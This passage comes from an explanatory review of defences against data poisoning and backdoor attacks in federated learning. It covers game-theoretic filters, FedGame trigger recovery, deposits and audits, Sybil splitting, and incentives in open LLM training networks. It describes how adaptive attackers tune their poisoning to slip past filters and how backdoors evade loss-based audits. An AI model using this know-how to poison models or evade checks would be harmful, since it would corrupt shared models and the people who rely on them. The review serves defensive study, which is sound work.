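| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
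| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without a filter, the attacker would poison every sample and get 1. The filter completely stops that full-strength attack, so a test against it would make Δ appear to be 1. But an attacker who poisons half the samples still gets 0.25 with the filter in place, so the true Δ is 0.75.

The attacker's best response always gives up half of its weight and yields a payoff of (R + θ)²/(4λ), so a better reputation is very valuable to it. With θ = 0.4 and λ = 1, the payoff is 0.09 for a client with a reputation of 0.2 and 0.49 for one with a reputation of 1. An attacker could gain by behaving honestly for some time before poisoning, but the game covers one round at a time and doesn't include this option.

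### Why the strongest filter always wins

The attacker's payoff falls as λ rises, and the server loses only what the attacker gains. The server therefore does best with the highest λ allowed, which Wehbi and colleagues set to 1.0 in their experiments.

Making the filter stronger has no downside for the server in this game, because honest clients have ρ = 0 and so keep the weight R + θ whatever λ is. A real filter would also cut the weight of honest clients with unusual data. Wehbi and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say they choose the upper limit on λ with it in mind, but the server's payoff doesn't include it. In effect, whoever sets the limit chooses the filter's strength, rather than deriving it from the game.

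The paper describes the server and the attacker as moving at the same time, but also says that the server anticipates the attacker's response. The order of moves makes no difference here, because the strongest filter is the server's best choice against any amount of poison.

Wehbi and colleagues prove that the simplified game has an equilibrium. They call it an approximate equilibrium of the original game, in which the total weight isn't constant. The approximation gets worse as the attacker controls more clients. If 12 of 40 clients with equal reputations are malicious and each of the 12 gives up half its weight, the total falls 15% below C, and each malicious client has about 18% more influence than the simplified formula gives it.

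### Charging the server for a stronger filter

The following extension is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose there is one malicious client, and the server announces λ before the attacker chooses ρ. A filter of strength λ costs the server c × λ, in the same units as the attacker's payoff (again without the constant C). The server chooses λ to minimise the damage plus this cost.

1. If λ is at most (R + θ)/2, the attacker poisons everything. The server loses (R + θ) − λ + cλ. This falls as λ rises if c is below 1, and rises if c is above 1.
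2. If λ is higher, the attacker holds back, and the server loses (R + θ)²/(4λ) + cλ. When c is below 1, this is lowest at λ = (R + θ)/(2√c).
3. When c is above 1, the loss rises with λ throughout, so the best λ is zero.

When c is exactly 1, the server is indifferent between all strengths from zero to (R + θ)/2. When c is below 1, the attacker responds to the best filter by poisoning a share √c of its samples. With R + θ = 1:

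| Price of strength (c) | Best λ | Share poisoned | Damage | Cost of filter | Server's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.64 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| above 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If λ cannot exceed 1, as in the paper's experiments, the strongest filter is the right choice only when c is 0.25 or less.

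A server that expects a full-strength attack would choose λ = 1 for any c below 1, because that is just enough to cut a fully poisoned client's weight to zero. When c is low, this filter is too weak. At c = 0.04, for example, the server loses 0.29 instead of 0.20. When c is high, the filter is too strong, and at c = 0.64 the server loses 0.89 instead of 0.80. If c is between 0.75 and 1, this server would lose less with no filter, and could lose even less with a weaker one.

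In this game the attacker always attacks, because attacking is free and some poison always gets through. Suppose instead that an attack subtracts 0.1 from the attacker's payoff. At c = 0.04, a filter of strength λ = 2.5 reduces the attacker's gain from poisoning to exactly 0.1, so attacking no longer benefits it. If it stays out, the server's loss comes only from the filter and halves from 0.2 to 0.1. As in the filter game, the server gets this reduction only if the attacker believes the announced λ. If attacks are free, the server gains nothing by announcing λ first.

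The extension assumes that every increase in strength costs the same. In tests on photos, Li and colleagues found that the price rises. They tightened the limit on the size of updates while a fixed backdoor attack was under way:

| Limit on update size | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63.1% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 51.9% | 69.9% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 43.9% |

Tightening the filter once lowered accuracy by 11 points and attack success by 30. Tightening it again lowered accuracy by a further 16 points and attack success by a further 26. If a point of accuracy matters as much as a point of attack success, and the filter lowers accuracy by the same amount when nobody attacks, the first tightening is worthwhile only if more than 37% of training runs are attacked, and the second only if more than 61% are.

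### Tests on traffic signs

Wehbi and colleagues' full defence, FedBBA, looks for the direction in which the clients' updates contain the most extreme outliers. It groups clients by their position along that direction, then lowers the reputation of clients in suspicious groups and raises that of the others.

The tests used German and Belgian traffic signs. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 40 of the 300 clients at random, and up to 30% of those taking part were malicious. The backdoors used either a single trigger, a trigger whose intensity determined the wrong answer, or several triggers that had to appear together. The baselines were plain averaging and two other filters, RoPE and RDFL. RoPE looks for outliers in the directions in which updates vary most, while RDFL groups similar updates, removes suspicious ones and adds noise. The table shows how often the attack succeeded after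 the last round.

| Backdoor | Signs | Plain average | RoPE | RDFL | FedBBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger | German | 100% | 55.8% | 42.4% | 10.8% |
| Single trigger | Belgian | 100% | 56.7% | 53.5% | 1.1% |
| Varying intensity | German | 100% | 76.4% | 67.0% | 5.8% |
| Varying intensity | Belgian | 100% | 49.0% | 56.1% | 4.9% |
| Several triggers | German | 100% | 59.8% | 75.6% | 11.0% |
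| Several triggers | Belgian | 100% | 23.8% | 31.9% | 1.8% |

These figures put Δ at about 0.9 or more, but they probably overstate it. The attackers chose ρ with the formula above, which assumes that suspicion rises linearly with the amount of poison. The real filter detects outliers, and its suspicion need not rise linearly, so an attacker who tested different strengths against it might find a better one.

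The results also depend on how the two parts of the reputation score are balanced. When Wehbi and colleagues varied the balance, attack success on the German signs ranged from 16% to 45%, with no clear pattern. The balance they chose gave 16% in that test and 10.8% in the main one, so results probably vary by several percentage points by chance. The published formula for the stability part of the score is a variance, so it gives a higher reputation to clients whose updates fluctuate more, the opposite of what the paper's text describes.

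Accuracy on ordinary signs was within 1.3 points of plain averaging in all six tests, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. This suggests that the filter does little harm, but every test included an attack, so none measured the accuracy loss without one. The game also leaves out the computation the filter needs. In every round, the server has to search for the most revealing direction from several starting points, with up to 1,000 steps for each.

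### FedGame: testing what a model does

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *FedGame*, had already argued that most defences against backdoors assume an attacker who never changes its strategy. Their server has a small set of clean images and judges clients by how their models behave:

1. It averages all updates, including malicious ones, into a trial model that will probably contain the backdoor.
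2. It examines the trial model to work out the trigger and the wrong answer that the trigger is meant to produce.
3. It adds this trigger to its clean images and shows them to each client's model. The client's "genuine score" is the share of images for which the model does not give the wrong answer.
4. It combines the updates again, weighted by these scores.

The server doesn't know which clients are malicious, how much of their data they poison or what their trigger is. The attacker knows how the defence works, but not which trigger the server has recovered or how honest clients score. The attacker estimates its own score using its real trigger, tries different shares of poisoned data and picks the one that gives the highest sum of score and poisoned share. Jia and colleagues call this contest a Stackelberg game. In their formula the server optimises first, but in each round of training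 it looks for the trigger only after the updates have arrived.

With ten clients, six of them malicious, a strong attack on a photo task succeeded 99.8% of the time against plain averaging and 8.9% of the time against FedGame. An unpoisoned model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 8.4% of the images with the trigger, so the attack achieved almost nothing against FedGame. Krum and the median, like plain averaging, failed to stop the attack, but both need an honest majority, and most clients here were malicious.

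Attackers who adapted hardly reduced Δ. On handwritten digits, a fixed attack succeeded 9.75% of the time, and one that tuned its share of poisoned data succeeded 9.72% of the time. When the attacker also optimised the trigger, the figure rose to 12.4%. Poisoning less strongly doesn't help the attacker much, because a model that no longer reacts to the trigger passes the test but is useless to the attacker. The defence is weakest at its second step, because the server can't test for a trigger it fails to recover. A rough copy of the trigger was good enough, though. When Jia and colleagues cut the search for the trigger to a fifth of its usual length, the attack still succeeded only 13.2% of the time.

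The FedGame paper proves a limit on how far an attack can move the shared model. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl shape with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have. The limit compares FedGame under attack with FedGame without an attack, so it doesn't cover any accuracy FedGame loses relative to plain averaging when nobody attacks.

That loss could be significant. On the photo task, accuracy under attack was 74.8% with FedGame and 80.5% with plain averaging. Some of this gap may exist only under attack, because FedGame gives almost no weight to the six malicious clients and so loses their honest data too. If the full 5.7 points were also lost without an attack, and losing a point of accuracy were as bad as a one-point rise in attack success, FedGame would be worth using once about 6% of training runs came under attack.

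The server's payoff in the game doesn't include this loss or the computation time, which was 0.148 seconds per client per round on one graphics card. That adds up to about five minutes for ten clients over 200 rounds. With 1,000 clients per round, the same number of rounds would take about eight hours, unless the server tested several models at once. The clean images are fairly easy to get, because the defence still worked when they came from a different task, such as pictures of clothing for a model that reads digits. But the server has to run each client's model separately, so it can't use this defence if encryption hides individual updates.

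Wehbi and colleagues cite FedGame but compare FedBBA only with RoPE, RDFL and plain averaging. The two papers' success rates are not comparable because their federations and shares of malicious clients were very different.

### Preparing for many kinds of attack

FedGame defends only against backdoors. A server may also face attacks on overall accuracy, or both at once, without knowing which to expect. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning (Technical Report)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a defence for this case, and Li and colleagues developed it further in 2024.

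In this game, the server moves first and the attacker responds. Play continues over many rounds, and the shared model changes after each one. The attacker's type covers its aim, method and settings. The server doesn't know the type, but has a list of possible types and a probability for each. In the 2023 version, the server sees only the shared model, while the attacker also sees which of the selected clients are malicious.

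Before real training begins, the server simulates a small federation and uses it to learn a defence policy against many types of attack, including some trained to beat its current defence. The policy sets three numbers in each round: the limit on update size, the share of extreme values to drop, and the strength of a final clean-up of the model. During the first 50 to 100 rounds of real training, the server keeps adjusting the policy based on what it observes.

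Both stages are necessary. Under one attack meant to lower overall accuracy, a policy with only the first stage reached 61% accuracy on handwritten digits, one with only the second reached 41%, and one with both reached about 90%. That is almost the same as the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack.

Li and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a point at which neither side can gain noticeably by a small change in its strategy. This is weaker than a full equilibrium, because a large change might still help. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many iterations, each with 16 times as many samples, which makes 64 times as much simulation. The proof assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the server in proportion. This assumption is natural for attacks on overall accuracy but doubtful for backdoors, which can leave ordinary accuracy untouched. The proof also applies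 to a slower version of the algorithm than the one used in practice.

The defence was weaker when the server had less information about the attack. In a test on photos with an adaptive backdoor attack, the server was given the wrong answer the attacker wanted but not the trigger, and the attack still succeeded nearly half the time. The defence worked better when the server tried to recover the trigger during training, as in FedGame.

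In this game, unlike FedBBA's, the server's reward depends on how well the filtered model performs, so the reward falls when filtering reduces accuracy. That may be why filtering reduced accuracy so little. Without an attack, a version trained only on fixed attacks reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for plain averaging and 52.8% for a fixed combination of update limits and the median.

The reward does not include the computation and data needed for preparation. For the digits, the server simulated about 200,000 rounds, compared with 500 rounds of real training, although the simulated federation had only ten clients. A server that reused the policy could spread this computation over many training runs. The server also needs some trusted data to build the simulation. Accuracy under attack was 90% with 100 trusted images, but 69% with 20.

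The reward also omits privacy. During training, the server reconstructs approximate copies of clients' images from their updates to improve its simulation. Li and colleagues blur the copies to protect clients, but hospitals that joined a federation to keep their scans private might still prefer a weaker filter to having those scans reconstructed.

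## Deposits, payments and audits that make attacks unprofitable

A filter limits the damage an attacker can do to the model. A server that pays its clients can also reduce what an attacker earns, either by withholding payment for bad updates or by requiring a deposit that a client loses if an audit finds its update was poisoned.

In the example below, deterring an attacker who would gain $100 per poisoned client costs the server about $4 per client. This cost rises if someone else also pays the attacker or if audits often miss the poison. No deposit deters an attack that audits can't detect.

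### Paying only for updates that pass a test

The simplest scheme needs no deposit. Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, give the server 200 clean examples, which it keeps private. It knows what share of clients is malicious but not which ones. In each round:

1. Every client trains the model and sends it back.
2. The server measures each model's loss on the clean examples. Loss is a measure of error that counts confident mistakes more heavily.
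3. If the loss is below a threshold, the server pays the client a fixed reward, R, and includes its model in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and leaves the model out.

Training costs a client C per round, and a client that passes the test earns a reward R. If an honest client passes with probability P, its expected profit is P × R − C, so joining is profitable when R is greater than C/P. With a cost of 2 and an 80% chance of passing, the reward has to exceed 2.5. A poisoner who always fails the test loses C every round, so it would do better not to join.

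Commey and colleagues tested the scheme with 100 clients over 40 rounds, with C = 2 and R = 10. The malicious clients trained on data in which every label was wrong. The table shows final accuracy.

| Images | Malicious clients | Plain average | Krum | Payment scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 40% | 87.1% | 87.2% | 97.0% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
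| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 40% | 78.6% | 69.0% | 80.3% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

The scheme doesn't need an honest majority, because the server tests each model on data the server holds instead of comparing it with the other models. Krum's 0.3% accuracy is far below the 10% expected from guessing. Krum had probably selected a model from one of the malicious clients, which had all shifted the labels in the same way.

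These accuracies measure how well the test works as a filter, but not whether it deters attacks, because the simulated attackers kept attacking in every round however much they lost. Commey and colleagues also ran no experiment without attackers, so the break-even attack frequency is unknown.

Honest clients made an average profit of 7.56 to 7.79 per round, so they passed about 96% to 98% of the time. A reward of 2.1 would have been enough for the average client to profit. But a client with unusual data might pass less often, and part of the higher reward of 10 pays for keeping such clients in the federation. With a reward of 10, they profit if they pass more than 20% of the time, compared with more than 95% for a reward of 2.1.

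It is unclear how much the server paid in total. With half the clients malicious, the honest clients could have earned at most 50 × 40 × 10 = 20,000 on the digits task. The paper lists a total of about 31,200, which is what all 100 clients would have earned at the average honest profit. Either the server paid malicious clients too, or the total measures something else.

The test also rewards clients who do nothing. A client can send the server's own model back unchanged, pass, and collect 10 without paying the training cost of 2. Even an untrained model would pass, because with the usual loss function, a model that gives all ten answers equal probability has a loss of about 2.30, which is below the threshold of 2.5. The proof that poisoning is unprofitable compares it only with honest training and staying away. A server could prevent this by paying for how much an update improves the model,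 as Gauntlet does (described below).

### When an audit makes poisoning unprofitable

Withholding a reward can't cost the attacker more than the reward. A larger penalty requires money that the client has already handed over.

Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *FedMark-FM*, derive a condition for penalties of any size. Their setting is a market where organisations sell documents, model updates and other material for improving a large AI model. A seller who submits something poisoned gains up to g, and the market operator can take this gain away in two ways:

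- A hidden audit detects the poison with probability q, and the seller then pays a penalty K.
- The operator pays less for anything that looks suspicious, whether or not it carries out an audit. This is the risk discount.

The seller's extra profit is then at most g − q × K − risk discount. Poisoning is unprofitable when

q × K + risk discount ≥ g.

The probability q is usually lower than the share of clients that the operator audits, because an audit can miss the poison. If the operator audits 40% of clients and audits detect half of the poisoned contributions they check, q is 20%.

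In one of Tran-Truong and colleagues' simulated markets, the operator bought from no dishonest sellers under the full payment rule and from an average of three without the risk discount. The researchers don't claim that the rule would stop sellers who adapt to it.

### What deterrence costs the server

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose an attacker gains $100 for each client it poisons. Every client pays a $500 deposit, which it gets back unless an audit flags the client. An audit costs the server $10 and always detects poison, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the honest clients audited. There is no risk discount.

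1. The expected penalty has to be at least $100, so the server must audit 100/500 = 20% of clients.
2. Audits cost 20% × $10 = $2 per client.
3. An honest client expects to lose 20% × 2% × $500 = $2 through false accusations. The server has to add this to the client's pay, or joining becomes less attractive.

The total is $4 per client. If the deposit changes, the bill changes as follows:

| Deposit | Share of clients audited | Audits, per client | Compensation, per client | Total |
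|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100% | $10.00 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| $200 | 50% | $5.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 |
| $500 | 20% | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| $1,000 | 10% | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| $5,000 | 2% | $0.20 | $2.00 | $2.20 |

A larger deposit reduces the cost of audits but not the compensation. If the deposit is ten times larger, the server accuses a tenth as many honest clients but each of them loses ten times as much, so the compensation is always g times the false-accusation rate, here $100 × 2% = $2.

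Only a more accurate audit reduces the compensation. If the server re-audits every client that fails, and the errors of the two audits are independent, the false-accusation rate falls from 2% to 0.04% and the compensation from $2 to $0.04. Re-auditing honest clients would cost another $0.04 per client. But a hospital that failed the first audit because its patients are unusual will probably fail the second one too.

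The calculation assumes that the server doesn't keep the deposits it confiscates. If it did, the deposits would pay for the compensation, but the server would profit from every false accusation.

The table leaves out the cost to clients of locking up their deposits, which the server also has to cover. At 5% annual interest, locking up $1,000 for a week costs a client about $1. With this cost included, a deposit of about $1,000 gives the lowest total, $4 per client. A $5,000 deposit would bring the total to about $7.

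If audits miss some of the poison, the server has to audit more clients. When audits detect only half of it, the server has to audit 40% of clients, which doubles the cost to $8. When they detect less than 20%, a $500 deposit doesn't make attacks unprofitable even if the server audits every client.

The total cost of audits doesn't depend on the number of clients if the attacker's prize is fixed. In the example from the section on client numbers, an attacker who controlled 1% of 200,000 clients won $50,000, or $25 per poisoned client. Ignoring what those clients cost the attacker, the server would have to audit 5% of all clients to deter the attack. Spread over the whole federation, this costs $1 per client, or $200,000 in total. With a million clients, the gain per poisoned client is only $5 and the server needs to audit 1%, but the total is still $200,000, twice what the model was worth.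 If a robust aggregation rule forced the attacker to control 10% of clients, the audit bill would fall to $20,000. Audits therefore work better when combined with robust aggregation.

As with an announced filtering rate, an audit rate deters only attackers who believe it.

### Attackers with other income

The gain g has to include everything the attacker gets from poisoning, from any source. Commey and colleagues count only the server's payment and the client's costs, but an attacker working for a competitor may care little about losing that payment.

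Suppose a competitor adds $300 to the attacker's gain from each poisoned client in the deposit example. The gain rises to $400, so the server has to audit 80% of clients, and its bill rises from $4 to $16 per client. If the competitor adds $900, the gain is $1,000, and even auditing every client isn't enough with a $500 deposit. A government that wants to damage the model may not weigh money against damage.

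The scheme without deposits has a similar limit. Suppose an honest model passes the test 97% of the time and a poisoned one 5% of the time, and the attacker gets its outside payment only if the poisoned model passes. If the reward for passing is 10, poisoning pays more on average than honest training once the outside payment exceeds 184. If the attacker poisons more gently and passes half the time, the outside payment only has to exceed 9.4.

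A backdoored update can pass an audit as often as an honest one, because the model behaves normally on clean data. Any outside payment then makes the attack profitable, and the attacker also collects the server's reward. A deposit doesn't help, because the server can't confiscate it without detecting the backdoor. Commey and colleagues leave backdoors to future work. FedGame's method of reconstructing the trigger could serve as the audit, but it would make each audit cost more.

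In *CoSIFL* (Xie, Zhang and Yin, 2025), each client checks the shared model on its own private test data and raises an alarm if the model seems poisoned. The server sets a total reward, and clients compete for it through the data they contribute and the reliability of their alarms. A hospital with unusual patients might notice damage that the server's own test data would miss. But neither the clients nor the server know a backdoor's trigger. Clients also add random noise to their updates for privacy, and Xie and colleagues warn that too much noise distorts the signals on which the rewards depend.

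### Who can afford a deposit

A hospital can easily afford a $500 deposit, but few phone owners would pay one to help train a keyboard app. The deposit is a greater obstacle to poor honest clients than to an attacker with a rich sponsor. If clients in poorer areas stay out, the model may work worse for people in those areas.

Even small deposits can be large compared with the rewards. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) proposes a deposit of at least $10 to $50 per identity. The model's users would pay $0.001 to $0.01 per two-hour round, and 70% of that would go to the clients. If there were as many users as clients, each client would earn at most $0.007 per round. A client would then need about four months to earn $10 at the highest fee, and more than three years at the lowest. The proposal also includes a temporary subsidy, which would shorten the wait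 in the early rounds.

### Splitting one client into many

A scheme that pays each client a fixed amount gives everyone a reason to register several times. Identity checks make this harder, but Onobhayedo and Oamen also try to remove the profit. They have designed but not built a system whose rewards have three parts:

- a base reward for every identity that takes part
- an adjustment for the quality of the client's past contributions
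- a bonus for moving the model in a direction that earlier rounds have not explored, measured on the combined update

If an attacker splits one update among n identities, the parts still add up to the same update, so the bonus doesn't grow. Leaving quality adjustments aside, the attacker gains only n − 1 extra base rewards. Each identity requires a deposit and a proof that it runs on a real device. According to their theorem, splitting pays only if

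(n − 1) × base reward > n × (deposit + cost of proof).

If the deposit is at least as large as the base reward, this can never hold.

The theorem treats the deposit as money spent, though a client that breaks no rules gets it back. The real cost is the lost interest, and Onobhayedo and Oamen count only that in another of their proofs. If the base reward is $0.005 per two-hour round, a fake identity earns about $22 a year, while the interest on a $10 deposit is $0.50. The deposit would have to be about $440 for the interest alone to make splitting unprofitable. A smaller deposit works only if the server can detect fake identities and confiscate their deposits, or if the proof costs more than the identity earns.

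The theorem also assumes that the combined update contains only the attacker's update. When there are other clients and individual updates are encrypted, the server has to divide the bonus without seeing who earned it. If it pays every identity equally, an attacker alongside nine honest clients gets 10% of the bonus with one identity and 53% with ten.

Tran-Truong and colleagues penalise duplicates instead. If splitting a contribution across identities raises its apparent value by at most E, the gain from using k identities is at most E − r × (k − 1) × δ, where r is the share of duplicates that the operator detects and δ is the penalty for each. With E = 30, r = 0.96 and δ = 20, a participant could still gain up to about 11 by using two identities, but would lose at least 8 by using three. They measured a detection rate close to 0.96 on reworded copies of text, but split model updates may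 be harder to recognise.

### Privacy makes splitting more profitable

*Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a pool of rewards. In the first, everyone can see each client's quality score, and rewards are proportional to that score. In the second, each client proves cryptographically that its score is above a threshold without revealing the score, and all clients that pass receive the same reward.

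Suppose n honest clients have an average score of Q_h, and an attacker has K identities that each score Q_s. If all of them pass, the attacker's share of the rewards is

- with public scores: K × Q_s / (n × Q_h + K × Q_s)
- with hidden scores: K / (n + K)

The second share is larger whenever honest clients score higher than fake ones, which is what a useful score should ensure. With 20 honest clients scoring 75 and fake ones scoring 50, the shares are:

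| Fake identities | Public scores | Hidden scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 83.3% |

Public scores reduce the attacker's share but don't stop it from growing with the number of identities. The formulas assume that every identity brings the same stake. If an attacker instead had to divide a fixed stake among its identities, adding identities wouldn't change its share with hidden scores, because that system pays in proportion to stake.

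Sendros and colleagues also ran both systems while 30 clients trained a model on handwritten digits. Five of the clients did no useful work. Two sent zeros, two sent random noise and one resent old updates. These five received 10.3% of the rewards when scores were public and 24.5% when they were hidden, averaged over three runs.

Most of the problem came from how the server calculated the scores. It measured how closely each update matched the direction of the average of all ten updates in the round, including the one it was scoring. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, while random noise stays the same size, so noise makes up a growing share of the average. In one run, the average score of honest clients fell from 72 in the first five rounds to 28 in the last five, while that of the noise senders rose from 6 to 49. In the last four rounds, only noise senders passed the threshold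 of 50, and they received all the rewards.

Comparing each update with the average of the others would remove this error but complicate the cryptographic proofs. The prototype also does not tie a proof to the score the server calculated, so a client could prove a score it had made up. Hiding the scores would raise the blockchain fees to an estimated 2.3 times those of the public system.

### Gauntlet: open registration with real payments

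*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test of its reward system, Gauntlet, on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token. Anyone could register without approval or identification. The participants trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds and received tokens with monetary value.

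They trained on public web text, so the validators, who check updates and set rewards, had access to all the data. The validators carried out three kinds of check:

- Usefulness: a validator applies an update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on randomly chosen text. It could do this for only five participants per round, so it ranked those five and kept a running rating for everyone, much like a chess rating.
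- Original work: each participant gets its own portion of text in every round. A genuine update should reduce the loss more on that text than on other text. A copied update shows no such difference, and the copier's score drifts towards zero.
- Basic rules: an update that is late, missing, in the wrong format or based on an outdated model costs the participant a quarter of its score. Five failures in a row leave it with 24%.

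The second check also works against people who register several times and send the same update from each account. To earn from ten accounts, they have to do about as much training as ten honest participants.

Each account's reward is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score in the network. If ten graphics cards working together score 10 and a single card scores 1, one account with all ten cards earns 100 units, while ten separate accounts earn 10 units in total. The advantage of using one account depends on how the score rises with computing power. If ten cards together scored only about 3.2, ten separate accounts would earn just as much.

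In each round, only the 15 highest-scoring participants contributed to the model. The system scaled their updates to the same size and weighted them equally.

The resulting model was about as good as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. Both models scored 51.0% on a test of completing everyday descriptions, and on easy science questions the new model scored 59.2% and the conventional one 58.9%. The new model may have needed more text, since Lidin and colleagues estimate that it was trained on 100 to 200 billion tokens (word fragments), compared with 120 billion for the conventional model.

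There is less evidence about how participants tried to cheat. Lidin and colleagues describe copying and duplicate registration as problems an open network has to solve, but don't say how often they occurred. They observed that scaling the updates greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants. The model learned faster than the conventional one in the first half of training, which suggests that some participants processed more text than the standard program required or tuned their settings to earn more.

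The paper acknowledges that its checks may miss some malicious behaviour and that a participant with a good rating can send one harmful update before its score falls. Its experiments didn't include backdoors, which could pass a check based on average loss.

The Gauntlet paper also doesn't report how much the network paid out or how much the validators' computing cost. It shows that an open, paid training run can produce a competitive model, but not whether the run's defences were worth what they cost.

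### Later and larger runs

Much larger experiments followed *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) mentions models of 8 billion and 72 billion parameters trained with the same reward scheme. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished 72-billion-parameter model, which participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

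Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, an older model of similar size trained in a data centre on 2 trillion tokens, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests, including one on completing everyday descriptions, where it scored 80.6% and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3%.

Registration was open, but each participant was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres. Most people can't meet that expectation, which also makes fake participants expensive. The organisers also had fewer participants than planned and had to extend the training schedule. If a server relies on rewards, they have to be large enough to attract honest work as well as to discourage attacks.

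Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that an earlier Bittensor project gave the entire reward to the participant with the best model, which encouraged participants to hoard their models instead of sharing them. Their new design pays a fixed amount for each verified piece of work. To verify work, validators secretly choose a participant, repeat part of its training and compare the results.

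Such an audit checks whether the participant followed instructions, so it could expose a backdoor even if the validator doesn't know the trigger. But repeating a fifth of the work adds about a fifth to the computing bill. The audit also stops participants from improving on the prescribed method. And the validator needs the participant's training data, which hospitals and phone owners join a federation to avoid handing over. Gauntlet's check for original work also requires that data.
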